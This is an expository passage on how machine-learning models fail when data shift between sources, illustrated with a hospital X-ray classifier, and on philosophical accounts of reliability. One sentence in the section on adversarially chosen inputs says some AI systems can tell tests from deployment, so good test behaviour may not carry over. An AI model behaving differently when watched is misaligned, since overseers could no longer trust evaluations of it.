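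D'Amour and colleagues found milder versions of this in medicine. Ten networks for detecting eye disease differed only in the random start of their last stage of training. Their AUCs varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two were calibrated almost identically on four familiar cameras but quite differently on the new one. Ten networks for skin conditions also varied in accuracy on one of the darker skin types by more than chance would easily explain, though the researchers call this result exploratory.

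More test images from hospital A would not help, because the rival models have the same true error there. A convergence guarantee would not help either, because an algorithm that is certain to find a best model for A may return any of the tied models, and the images on which they disagree may be common at B. D'Amour and colleagues propose testing directly for the behaviour that users need, which they argue need not make a model less accurate on ordinary data.

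### Do Bayesian methods notice the change?

Averaging over many models seems well suited to this problem. If models that fit A's data equally well disagree about an unfamiliar image, their average will be less confident, and the doctor will have a warning.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared several ways of producing probabilities on increasingly altered data, including 80 distortions of the pictures in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortions grew. Temperature scaling, a popular method, adjusts a network's confidence until it is calibrated on held-out data. It worked well on undistorted pictures, but its calibration error rose sharply on heavily distorted ones. A model's calibration at hospital A is therefore weak evidence that it will be calibrated at hospital B.

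In tests by Ovadia and colleagues, ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, gave the best results on strongly distorted images. Five networks were enough for most of the benefit. Ovadia and colleagues class ensembles as non-Bayesian because the method does not compute a posterior. Variational inference, which replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, did worst on ordinary handwritten digits and best on heavily rotated or displaced ones. Most methods gave confident answers when networks trained on digits were shown images that were not digits. Averaging did well in these tests, but the results do not support the stronger claim that a more Bayesian method is always safer.

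Averaging over the posterior can also do harm, as *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021) discusses. For example, suppose 400 pixels at the edge of the picture are black (zero) in all of hospital A's images. The weights on those pixels don't affect the likelihood, so their posterior is the same as their prior, say independent normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. Hospital B's scanner adds a white border, which sets all 400 pixels to 1. Each model drawn from the posterior now adds a random amount to its score, with a standard deviation of 0.1 × √400 = 2.

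In a simple logistic model, an image with a score of 3 should get a probability of 95%. Averaging over this noise lowers it to 87%. The label stays the same because the noise is symmetric, but in a network with hidden units, the noise can switch on units that should be off and so change the label. An engineer who uses only the most probable setting of the weights avoids this problem, because the weights that cause the noise stay at zero, where the prior peaks, when the data don't move them.

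The Bayesian calculation is correct by its own standards, because the prior allowed the border to matter and A's data never tested whether it does. But nobody believed that prior. The single setting does better only because the border is irrelevant. If B's scanner recorded something important in the border, ignoring it would be a mistake.

### Does the best model at A remain the best at B?

On the rebuilt ImageNet test, accuracies fell but the ranking of the models hardly changed. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found a similar pattern much more widely. Models' accuracy on data like the training data was strongly correlated with their accuracy on shifted data, across different designs, training times and amounts of training data. The pattern held for satellite images and wildlife photographs as well as for standard test sets. It was weaker for some artificial distortions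 and for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images.

If hospital B could rely on such a pattern, it could choose the model that did best at A, but it still would not know what error to expect. The correlation is compatible with D'Amour and colleagues' results, because Miller and colleagues compared a wide range of models. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiments, a larger network scored 86.2% on ImageNet, compared with 75.9% for the standard one. On ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and settings, it scored 52.0%, compared with 25.9%. Test scores predicted this large difference between designs, but they were little help in predicting which of 50 nearly equal networks would do best on distorted pictures.

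The correlation can also reverse. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy labels and task-irrelevant features together can be enough to make accuracy on shifted data fall as accuracy on the original data rises. Shortcuts can contribute by crowding out the features that matter. The five pneumonia networks trained on different mixes ranked in Indiana in exactly the opposite order to their home tests, but the example is imperfect because each network had a different home test.

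The 2026 sepsis study offers some support for the optimistic view. Epic's second version beat the first on every measure at all four health systems, though the level of performance varied a great deal. But the second version was adjusted locally, so the study compares two products as hospitals use them and is not a clean test of whether rankings carry over to new sources. Accuracy on the line is an observed regularity with known exceptions, some of them in medical images. Hospital B therefore has reason to prefer a model that did much better, but little reason if the margin was a fraction of a point.

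### Models that change their own data

So far the source has changed for reasons unrelated to the classifier. A prediction can also alter the outcome, which Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call performativity. A bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely. If θ stands for the model's weights, the source becomes D(θ), a distribution that depends on them, and the quantity to minimise is the performative risk:

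PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on cases from D(θ)

Retraining is the usual response to changing data. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces would return the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the two can differ, and the same formulas fit the bank. Let x be +1 for applicants with poor credit records and −1 for those with good ones. The model predicts default with probability ½ + θx, and the actual probability is

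½ + 0.2x + 0.2θx

where the last term is the effect of the bank's own predictions. Before the bank uses any model, 70% of applicants with poor records default, so the first model has θ = 0.2. Its predictions raise the rate to 74%. Retraining gives θ = 0.24, then 0.248, and so on towards 0.25, where the model predicts 75% and 75% default.

This stable model is perfectly calibrated when checked against the outcomes, but five of the 75 percentage points come from the interest rates it led the bank to charge. It also isn't the best model by the bank's own measure, average squared error. With θ = ⅓, the bank would predict 83% when the actual rate was 77%, yet its error would be 0.183 instead of 0.188, because the exaggerated predictions make the outcomes more predictable. Neither calibration nor squared error counts the harm to borrowers. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social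 Events* (2025) finds predictors that shape the data while making predictions computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes, and asks whether such predictions are valuable.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if the loss function is well behaved enough and small changes in the model cause only small changes in the data. In the bank example, each round of retraining leaves the model a fifth as far from the stable model as it was before. Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. For example, if an app predicts a traffic jam whenever the road was busy the day before, and all its users avoid predicted jams, the prediction can be wrong every day. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, the stable model is also close to the optimal one. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods for finding stable models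 converge to the model with the highest performative risk. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes variants of retraining that penalise large jumps between rounds.

Hospitals face the same difficulty when they evaluate a sepsis alarm already in use. The 2026 study counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. An alarm that prompted these steps could therefore help to make itself count as correct, while one that prevented sepsis by leading to early treatment would count as false. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the alerts may have inflated the measured accuracy. They found that the sepsis rate had stayed in line with earlier rates, which makes a large effect less likely, though the earlier version of the alarm had also been sending alerts.

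### Inputs chosen to influence the model

People may also change their data to get the answer they want. Perdomo and colleagues simulate loan applicants who can alter some features, such as their number of open credit lines, with a penalty that grows with the size of the change. If the model's score is a weighted sum, applicants do best by shifting each of these features in proportion to its weight. Their chance of repaying stays the same in the simulation, so the features become less informative because the bank relies on them. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) notes that research on such behaviour usually starts from what the applicants want, whereas performative prediction only assumes that the data respond smoothly to the model.

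Someone who knows the weights of an image classifier can alter its output more with smaller changes to the image. Suppose a linear classifier uses 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.05 or −0.05. Random changes of 1% in the brightness of every pixel would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by 0.05. If someone chooses the direction of each change to match the sign of that pixel's weight, the effects add up to 0.01 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 5. A change that a radiologist would probably not see is then enough to turn a 92% probability of a healthy lung into 8%.

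D'Amour and colleagues analysed a related case in a simplified neural network, where a small shift of all the inputs, chosen to mislead one network, roughly tripled that network's error but hardly affected another with the same error on ordinary inputs. An attacker therefore exploits arbitrary choices made in training, which a held-out test does not reveal. As with a reused test set, Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies. Some recent AI systems can also tell whether they are being tested or deployed, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to deployment.

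### The premises that fail

Each of these failures makes something the four kinds of justification assume either false or irrelevant to hospital B, but none of them refutes a theorem.

| What happens | Held-out testing | Learning theory | Bayesian inference | Convergence to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The source changes | New cases are further draws from the tested source | Training cases and new cases share a source | What the analyst learns about labels at A applies at B | The source stays fixed as data accumulate |
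| Many models tie on the test | Equal error at A means equal merit | Coming close to the best model at A is enough | The prior is sensible where there are no data | Tied models are equally good answers |
| The model changes the data | The source does not depend on the model | The source is fixed before the algorithm picks a model | The likelihood includes every cause of the labels | There is one fixed target |
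| Someone chooses inputs to fool the model | New cases are independent of the model | Average error over random cases is what matters | The way a case was chosen says nothing about its label | Success means low average error |

The Bayesian entry for a changed source needs qualifying in the case of pure covariate shift, which does not change the probability of each label given the image. A posterior for that relation therefore remains valid at B if the prior and likelihood were right. But it may provide very little information about images that were rare at A, and the prior then determines the answer, as it did with the white border.

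No method can be guaranteed to work at hospital B without assumptions about B. Suppose that in one possible world radiologists at B label every image as those at A would, and in another they give every image the opposite label. Hospital A's data are the same in both worlds, however many images it collects, so an algorithm that sees only those data cannot respond to the difference. If the model it returns errs on a share r of B's images in one world, it errs on 1 − r in the other, and one of these is at least 50%. The world with reversed labels is absurd, and a Bayesian can give it a negligible prior probability, just as a frequentist can leave it out of the background assumption. Both must justify this from what they know about hospital B, since no number of images from A could justify it.

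## What can still be guaranteed when the data may change?

Hospital B cannot rule out that its labels are reversed by studying more images from A, but it does not have to assume that nothing has changed. It could instead assume that the two hospitals differ only slightly, or only in their mix of patients. If it learns the right diagnosis after each prediction, it can get weaker guarantees that need no assumption about the source of the data.

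### A bound on the error at the new hospital

Let R_A(h) and R_B(h) be a model's true errors at the two hospitals. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that every model h in a class satisfies

R_B(h) ≤ R_A(h) + D + λ

Here D measures how differently the images are distributed at A and B, judged only by how often models in the class disagree with each other. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of models in the class, between the pair's rates of disagreement at A and B. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error, R_A + R_B, that any single model in the class achieves.

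To prove this, let h* be the model with the lowest combined error at A and B. At B, h errs only where h* errs or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate at B is at most D higher than at A, and at A they disagree only where one of them errs. So the error of h at B is at most R_B(h*) + D + R_A(h) + R_A(h*), which is the bound. For example, if the classifier errs on 2% of images at A, D is 3 percentage points, and some model errs on 1% at A and 1.5% at B, the classifier's error at B is at most 7.5%.

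A held-out test at A estimates the first term. Unlabelled images from both hospitals are enough to estimate D, but the allowance for sampling error is large. With m′ images from each hospital and a class of VC dimension d, it is

4√((2d ln(2m′) + ln(2/δ)) / m′)

For half-planes and 50,000 images from each hospital, this comes to 15 percentage points at 95% confidence. For a class of large networks, D alone can make the bound vacuous. Zech and colleagues trained a network that could almost always tell which hospital system an X-ray came from. That network and a model that never flags anything disagree on nearly all images from one system and almost none from the other. If the class contains both models, D is close to 1, even if the features that identify the hospital system are unrelated to disease.

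We cannot determine λ from unlabelled images alone. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that estimating it usually takes some labelled cases from the new source. Suppose the images at A and B have the same distribution, so D is zero, and the best model errs on 1% of A's images. If B's radiologists label images as A's would, λ is 2% and the bound for the classifier is 4%. If they reverse every label, λ is 100%, even though the unlabelled images are the same.

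### Why similar images are not enough

A better algorithm would not remove the need for an assumption like this. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) studies algorithms that receive labelled cases from one source and only unlabelled cases from another. It considers three assumptions: that cases are similarly distributed in both sources when labels are ignored, that some model in the class does well on both sources, and that only covariate shift has occurred. It proves that the covariate shift assumption and either one of the others do not together guarantee successful learning.

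If no image can appear at both hospitals, assuming covariate shift places no constraint on how labels at one relate to labels at the other. The assumption helps only when some images could come from either hospital, or when another assumption connects the labels of similar images.

Even favourable assumptions may not make the problem easy. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, even when a small class contains a perfect model for the new source, the total number of cases needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also describe settings in which most of these cases can be unlabelled ones from the new source, which are often much cheaper than labelled ones.

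Engineers have also trained networks to compute features that have the same distribution at both hospitals, hoping that a model that does well on these features at A will do well at B. This can fail, and *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a counterexample. For example, suppose half the images at each hospital show a collapsed lung, and the network gives A's collapsed lungs the same features as B's healthy ones, and A's healthy lungs the same features as B's collapsed ones. The features then have the same distribution at both hospitals, but a model can make no errors at A and be wrong about every patient at B.

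### Reweighting the old cases

If covariate shift is the only change and every kind of image at B also occurs at A, the hospital can correct for it by importance weighting. It gives each of A's cases the weight

w(x) = P_B(x) / P_A(x)

and averages the weighted losses. Kinds of image that are twice as common at B count double, so the average estimates the loss at B. In the earlier example, one in ten patients had scarred lungs at A and four in ten at B. Each scarred case gets a weight of 4 and each unscarred case a weight of ⅔. The prediction sets missed the right diagnosis for 55% of scarred patients and 5% of the others, so the weighted miss rate is 0.1 × 4 × 55% + 0.9 × ⅔ × 5% = 25%. This matches the 75% coverage calculated before.

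The price is a smaller effective sample, because a few heavily weighted cases can dominate the average. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

n̂ = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The table applies it to 10,000 labelled images from A when 40% of patients at B have scarred lungs. The last column gives the result of putting n̂ into Hoeffding's inequality.

| Scarred lungs at A | Weight of each scarred case | Effective sample size | 95% margin of error |
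|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 | 10,000 | 1.4 points |
| 10% | 4 | 5,000 | 1.9 points |
| 1% | 40 | 611 | 5.5 points |
| 0.1% | 400 | 62 | 17 points |

Small differences in many features have the same effect. Suppose each image has 100 independent, normally distributed features with a standard deviation of 1, and each feature's average is 0.2 higher at B. The average squared weight is then e⁴, or about 55, and 10,000 images are worth about 183. If the averages differ by 0.3, the average squared weight is e⁹, or about 8,100, and the 10,000 images are worth little more than one. The logarithm of the average squared weight is a Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) reports error bounds for importance-weighted classifiers that depend on divergences of this kind.

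These calculations also assume that the hospital knows the weights. In practice, engineers estimate them, for instance by fitting a model that predicts which hospital an image came from and calculating the weights from its predicted odds. Reweighting the training data can also make learning worse. Ben-David and colleagues describe pairs of tasks that look identical in the data available for training, yet reweighting greatly improves learning in one and badly damages it in the other.

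### Prediction sets for a different mix of patients

The same weights can correct conformal prediction. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) weights each calibration score by w(x) and adds an infinite score, carrying the new image's weight, at the top of the list. The threshold is the score at which the running total of the weights, starting from the lowest score, first reaches 90% of their sum.

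Without a shift, each of the 1,000 cases (999 for calibration and one new) is equally likely to be the new one. Under covariate shift, each case's chance of being the new one is proportional to its weight. The weighted threshold accounts for this, so coverage at B is at least 90% on average if the weights are right.

When the two hospitals' patients barely overlap, the sets become large. Suppose 0.1% of A's patients have scarred lungs and only one of the 999 calibration cases does. A new scarred patient at B then carries about 29% of the total weight. The running total cannot reach 90% before the infinite score, so the method lists all ten diagnoses. The list is useless to the doctor for diagnosis, but she can see from it that A's data contain almost no information about such patients.

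Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections and created a shift by resampling the test cases. Across 5,000 random splits, ordinary conformal intervals covered 90.2% of cases without the shift and 82.2% with it. Under the shift, weighted intervals covered 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. X-rays would be a much harder test, because this problem had only five features and one of the two ways of estimating the weights exactly matched the form of the artificial shift.

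A hospital sometimes needs very little information to find the weights. Tibshirani and colleagues imagine a hospital B that keeps one sensitive characteristic of each patient private and reports only how common it is. If patients with the same characteristic are alike at both hospitals, that proportion determines the weights. In the scarred-lung example, B would only have to report the 40%. According to Angelopoulos and colleagues, researchers have also developed a weighted method for label shift.

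### A limit on the loss of coverage

Often nobody knows how the source is changing, only that recent cases are probably more relevant than old ones. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, let the analyst fix weights between 0 and 1 in advance, without estimating any ratio of distributions. For independent cases, they prove that

loss of coverage ≤ 2 Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

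where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the source of calibration case i and the source of the new case. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any event.

Suppose the newest case has a weight of 0.99 and each earlier one has 99% of the weight of the case after it. If the source drifts by at most 0.01 percentage points per case, coverage falls by at most 2 points. The guarantee is weaker soon after a sudden change. If the hospital replaced its scanner k cases ago and nothing else has changed, a related bound limits the loss in coverage to 0.99ᵏ, which is 37 points after 100 cases and 5 points after 300.

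Barber and colleagues applied these weights to records of electricity transfers between two Australian states, with a target coverage of 90%. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2% of the values, and the weighted method covered 89.0%. When they also gave recent cases more weight in fitting the model, coverage was 89.3% and the intervals were narrower than those from ordinary conformal prediction. After they shuffled the records, which makes them exchangeable, all three methods covered about 90%.

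The theorem holds for any data, but the bound is small only if the distances are small, and the hospital does not know them. A sharper version compares only the distributions of the scores, so it ignores changes in the images that do not affect the scores. But if B's cases are nothing like A's, only weights of zero can help, and they make every set list all diagnoses.

### Adjusting after every prediction

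If hospital B learns each patient's true diagnosis soon after the prediction, it can correct its sets as it goes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the permitted miss rate after every case:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target miss rate, γ is the step size, and errₜ is 1 if the set omitted the right diagnosis and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.005, each miss lowers the permitted miss rate by 0.45 percentage points, which makes later sets larger. Each success raises it by 0.05 points.

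The permitted rate cannot drift far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0, the sets include every diagnosis, so there are no misses and the rate rises again. Above 1, the sets are empty, so every case is a miss and the rate falls. The adjustments over T patients must therefore nearly cancel out. If the permitted rate starts at α, the number of misses differs from αT by at most (1 − α + γ)/γ, which is 181 here. The actual miss rate is therefore within about 18 percentage points of α after 1,000 patients and 1.8 after 10,000, whatever the data. Gibbs and Candès also used their method to predict the volatility of share prices, and it kept coverage near 90% through the 2008 financial crisis. They show results for four of twelve shares, chosen because the non-adaptive method had clearly failed on them, but report that their method did well on all twelve.

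A program that ignores the data can meet the same long-run target. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) describes one that gives the widest possible interval 90% of the time and the narrowest otherwise. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) points out that the right long-run frequency does not ensure reliable coverage at any particular time. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) provides guarantees over shorter periods that do not require knowing the size of the shift.

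Protection against every possible sequence can also make the sets worse when the source is stable. If the sets had exactly 90% coverage for every patient, the number of misses in a million patients would still vary by chance around 100,000, with a standard deviation of 300. The adaptive method keeps the number within 181 of 100,000. It must therefore compensate for chance by giving later patients sets that are too large after too many misses, and sets that are too small after too few.

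Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, show when this conflict arises. They require the long-run miss rate to approach its target at least as fast as T^(−β), up to a constant, on every sequence. An algorithm can meet this requirement and still match the rate at which split conformal prediction approaches exact coverage on i.i.d. data if β is at most ½, but no algorithm can do both if β is larger. Their algorithm uses split conformal prediction and overrides it only when the long-run limit is about to be broken.

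### Competing with the best predictor

Other guarantees for arbitrary data compare a method with its rivals. Suppose hospital B runs ten programs that each estimate every patient's probability of sepsis, and then learns the outcome, recorded as 1 for sepsis and 0 otherwise. The loss for each patient is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so it lies between 0 and 1. A method's regret is its total loss minus that of the program that turns out to have done best.

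A standard algorithm from online learning, the branch of machine learning that studies such repeated predictions, averages the ten probabilities. It gives each program a weight proportional to exp(−ηL), where L is the program's total loss so far. For N programs and T patients,

regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The proof tracks the sum of exp(−ηL) over the programs, which starts at N. The final sum is at least the best program's term. In each round, the logarithm of the sum falls by at least η times the algorithm's loss in that round, minus η²/8, by the same inequality that gave the factor exp(s²/8) in the proof of Hoeffding's inequality. Together, these two facts give the bound, which is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), where it equals √(T ln N / 2). With ten programs and 10,000 patients, this is about 107, so the algorithm's average loss exceeds the best program's by at most 0.011.

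This guarantee is not probabilistic. It holds even if an adversary chooses the outcomes after seeing the predictions, but only because the algorithm may predict probabilities between 0 and 1. If it had to answer "yes" or "no" and the loss were the number of mistakes, the adversary could make every answer wrong, while either a program that always answers "yes" or one that always answers "no" would be right at least half the time.

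### Does low regret answer Hume?

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz uses this result to justify induction. Feldbacher-Escamilla (2019), in *Epistemic Engineering*, presents the approach as a successor to Reichenbach's defence of the straight rule. That defence assumed that frequencies have limits, and it did not single out the straight rule, since infinitely many other methods find the same limit. Schurz instead applies induction to the methods themselves. His meta-inductivist records how well each available method has predicted so far and gives more weight to the successful ones.

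Schurz first appeals to a mathematical proof that meta-induction will do nearly as well in the long run as the best available method, whether or not nature is uniform. He then points out that ordinary induction has so far predicted better than its rivals, such as clairvoyance, so meta-induction recommends using it now. He argues that this is not circular, because the appeal to past success relies on meta-induction, which the proof has justified independently.

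However, an algorithm that does nearly as well as the best available method may still do badly. If the best of the ten programs has an average loss of 0.40, the guarantee is only that the algorithm's average loss will be at most 0.411. The hospital could add a program that always answers 50%, and its loss would always be 0.25, but a doctor would learn nothing from its answers.

Comparing the algorithm with the single best program also hides changes in accuracy over time. Suppose one program is right about all of the first 5,000 patients and wrong about all of the next 5,000, while another does the reverse. Each has a total loss of 5,000. The algorithm follows the first program until that program's record is nearly as bad as the second's, so it is wrong about almost all of the last 5,000 patients. It still meets its guarantee because its total loss is close to that of either program.

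Feldbacher-Escamilla accepts that this justification is relative, and recommends demanding the best available option instead of absolute justification. This answers someone who asks why she should follow the method with the best record instead of choosing at random. But it gives her no reason to expect any method to succeed, and Hume's question was about that expectation.

### Fresh labels from hospital B

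Hospital B can learn how the classifier performs on its patients most directly by testing it there. If the total error is about 2%, around 750 randomly chosen images are enough to estimate it to within a percentage point with 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes nothing about the size of the error, requires about 18,400. But total error is a poor guide when only 0.3% of images show a collapsed lung, so the hospital should measure false alarms and misses separately.

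| What hospital B wants to know, with 95% confidence | Cases it needs | X-rays it must collect |
|---|---|---|
| Share of alarms that are correct, to within 5 points | 170 alarms | about 7,200 |
| Miss rate is below 5% | 59 collapsed lungs, none missed | about 20,000 |
| Miss rate is below 1% | 299 collapsed lungs, none missed | about 100,000 |

The figure of 170 assumes that about 13% of alarms are correct, as calculated earlier for hospital B. Radiologists can measure that share by checking only the alarms, but to measure the miss rate they must also examine images that the classifier did not flag. If B takes 100 X-rays a day, the tests in the table require about ten weeks, seven months and almost three years of data, respectively.

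However many cases the hospital tests, they can't show how long the result will stay valid, because they all come from the past. The hospital has to assume some limit on how fast the source changes. If the total variation distance between the current source and the source during the test grows by at most 0.01 percentage points a day, the classifier's error can change by at most one percentage point in 100 days.

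Under that assumption, old cases eventually do more harm than good. If B labels 100 images a day, averaging over more days reduces the sampling error but increases the possible error from drift. At an error rate of about 2%, the total uncertainty is smallest, at about 0.6 percentage points, when the hospital uses images from about the last six weeks.

Fresh labels can also improve the model. Ben-David and colleagues choose a model by minimising a weighted average of its errors on a few labelled cases from the new source and many from the old one. In their experiments on product reviews, models trained with suitable intermediate weights did better than models trained on either source alone or with all cases weighted equally.

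In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration warned that the performance of medical devices that use AI can change after release. It asked manufacturers that control this risk through monitoring to describe their monitoring plans when they apply to market a device. Its final guidance from December 2024 explains how manufacturers can get planned changes to such software authorised in advance. Both documents are for manufacturers, whose figures from many hospitals may not reveal a problem at one of them.

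How soon local monitoring detects a problem depends on the kind of error. If a new scanner doubled the false alarms at B, weekly alarms would rise from about 17 to 31, and staff could notice the increase before anyone had checked a diagnosis. If the scanner instead made the classifier miss 30% of collapsed lungs, it would miss one every eleven days on average, and the alarm count would hardly change. The hospital would find those misses only if radiologists kept reading images that the classifier had not flagged.

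## Is one kind of justification more basic than the others?

Suppose a scanner installed last week at hospital B makes the classifier miss 30% of collapsed lungs, and nobody there has had a chance to notice. A doctor at the hospital keeps relying on the classifier, with the same test results and monitoring reports to support her as before the scanner was installed. Philosophers disagree about whether she is still justified in doing so.

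According to internalism, justification depends only on what a person can assess from her own standpoint, such as her beliefs, her assumptions and the logical relations between them. None of these has changed, so the doctor is as justified as before. According to externalism, something outside her standpoint also matters, usually the method's actual reliability. According to the usual form of reliabilism, which is externalist, a belief is justified exactly when a process that is in fact reliable produced it, so the doctor has lost her justification without being able to tell.

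### Otsuka's map of statistics

In *Why does statistics matter to philosophy?*, Otsuka (2021) uses this distinction to classify schools of statistics. He compares Bayesian statistics to internalism. An analyst uses Bayes' theorem to deduce a posterior from her prior, her likelihood and the data, so the posterior is only as well justified as those premises. If she supports the prior with another belief, someone can ask what supports that belief, and so on without end. Some statisticians try to stop this regress with a prior intended to carry no information, and others set the prior from existing data, such as the known frequency of a disease. Otsuka doubts that existing data provide a firm foundation, because it is hard to say what it means to match a prior to data and why doing so is justified.

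Otsuka compares classical (frequentist) statistics to externalism. A hypothesis test resembles a medical instrument with certain rates of false positives and false negatives. If both rates really are low, a user is justified in accepting its results, even without being able to explain why. He sees a danger in this because software lets researchers run tests without examining the assumptions on which the error rates depend. He thinks this partly explains why so many published results cannot be reproduced.

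In a 2023 book, Otsuka also called model selection pragmatist, since its criteria can select a crude model that predicts well over a more detailed one. He linked machine learning to virtue epistemology, which explains justified belief by the abilities of the believer. A trained network would then be like a radiologist who is good at reading scans.

### Lin's reply

Lin (2024), in *Internalist Reliabilism in Statistics and Machine Learning*, argues that all four approaches can be internalist, and that classical statistics, model selection and machine learning also share a form of reliabilism. He reasons that a test's significance level covers every world the inquirer's background assumptions leave open, so she can deduce it without knowing which world is actual.

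In model selection and machine learning, the quantity to estimate is a model's expected accuracy after training on a sample of a given size, and the set of worlds is much larger. It might include every i.i.d. source with a smooth distribution. In 1973 Hirotugu Akaike proved, under certain assumptions, that the average of his estimator approaches the right value as the sample grows. Lin reports stronger results since 2020 for some versions of cross-validation, which are consistent for a broad range of models and have an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. These results support his claim that the fields share a standard. But expected accuracy is an average over training samples, so the results do not show how accurate a hospital's own model is.

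Lin's view is easiest to assess when an inquirer believes a false assumption. Suppose the regulator clears any classifier that makes at most 270 errors on 10,000 images. If the images are independent, a classifier with a true error rate of 3% passes about 4% of the time. But suppose the images come from 2,000 patients, five from each, and the classifier gets a patient's images either all right or all wrong. The regulator has no reason to suspect this. The classifier now passes if it is wrong about at most 54 patients, which happens about 24% of the time.

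An externalist concludes that the regulator's rule was unjustified from the start. On Lin's view the regulator was justified, because the false clearance rate was low in every world it considered possible, and Lin says this set need not contain the actual world. If the regulator learns about the repeated patients, it has to add worlds to the set, and the rule loses its justification. Lin's verdict is right if the question is whether the regulator was careless, and the externalist's is right if the question is whether the rule protected patients. Lin accepts that both kinds of justification have a role. He also describes an externalist version of his theory, in which the set contains every world compatible with what the inquirer *knows*. Nobody can know something false, so this set always contains the actual world and would have included dependent images from the start.

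A more serious difficulty is that an inquirer could choose convenient assumptions. If the regulator takes for granted that every classifier has an error below 3%, no worlds remain in which the hypothesis of a 3% error or more is true, so a rule that clears every classifier has a significance level of zero. Lin leaves open how inquirers should justify their background assumptions, so frequentists face the same regress that Otsuka describes for priors.

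### Evidence that an algorithm is reliable

Computational reliabilism applies the externalist idea to software. *Grounds for trust* (2019) states it for computer simulations, and Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025) extends it to machine learning. Durán holds that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it produces true outputs most of the time. Nobody has to understand how it works. His earlier *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism* treated reliability as a frequency. *Beyond transparency* treats it as a propensity, meaning how the algorithm would usually perform over an appropriate range of cases.

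People judge reliability by what Durán calls reliability indicators, which include technical performance, the use of expert knowledge and accepted science, and acceptance by other researchers after debate and replication. To show that technical performance isn't enough, he discusses a 2016 study by Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, who trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish people convicted of or wanted for crimes from other people. They reported an AUC of 0.954. When they retrained the network on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence against overfitting. Durán still denies that the network justifies believing that anyone is a criminal, because it has no connection with any accepted account of crime. The random-label test also can't show whether the network had found something about criminals or some other difference between the two sets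 of photographs, although Wu and Zhang tried to allow for lighting, angle and clothing.

Durán calls his theory externalist partly because the indicators are external to the algorithm. They need not be external to the believer, since a doctor can cite test results and expert reviews as her reasons. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) similarly describes reliability as giving people defeasible reasons, which new information can overturn. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* holds that people who answer for a system's use must justify believing its results rather than assume they are correct. In practice, even a hospital that accepts externalism has to rely on evidence it can assess, because it cannot observe reliability directly.

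Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, accept that reliability can justify believing the output of a model nobody understands, just as an expert birdwatcher can identify a bird without being able to explain how. But they argue that reliability cannot morally justify using a risk score to help decide whether to release a prisoner. The prisoner must be able to challenge the decision, and somebody must be accountable for it. The model cannot take into account extenuating circumstances that it was not built to consider. Smart and colleagues therefore want human procedures around the model that allow for challenge and accountability. Their objection does not count against reliabilism about belief, but a lower error rate would not answer it, since a person can be entitled to a hearing even if the judge is nearly always right.

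### Reliable over which cases?

Every theory that appeals to reliability must specify which cases count. This raises the reference-class problem, because one case belongs to many groups with different error rates. Suppose the classifier flags a collapsed lung in an image from an emergency patient with scarred lungs. In the test, 90% of flags were correct for emergency patients and 40% for patients with scarred lungs. Only two flagged patients belonged to both groups. Both flags were correct, but the exact 95% confidence interval for the proportion of correct flags in the combined group runs from 16% to 100%.

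Reichenbach advised using the narrowest group with reliable statistics. Here two groups qualify, neither contains the other, and their rates differ. An externalist can't settle which group to use by pointing to the facts, because the classifier really is reliable on emergency patients and unreliable on those with scarred lungs.

Durán leaves the same choice open when he adopts the philosopher William Alston's phrase "an appropriate range of cases". He acknowledges that an algorithm may be reliable only locally, citing IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments. He says it succeeded in the United States, though he notes reports that IBM exaggerated its abilities. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched local doctors' judgements.

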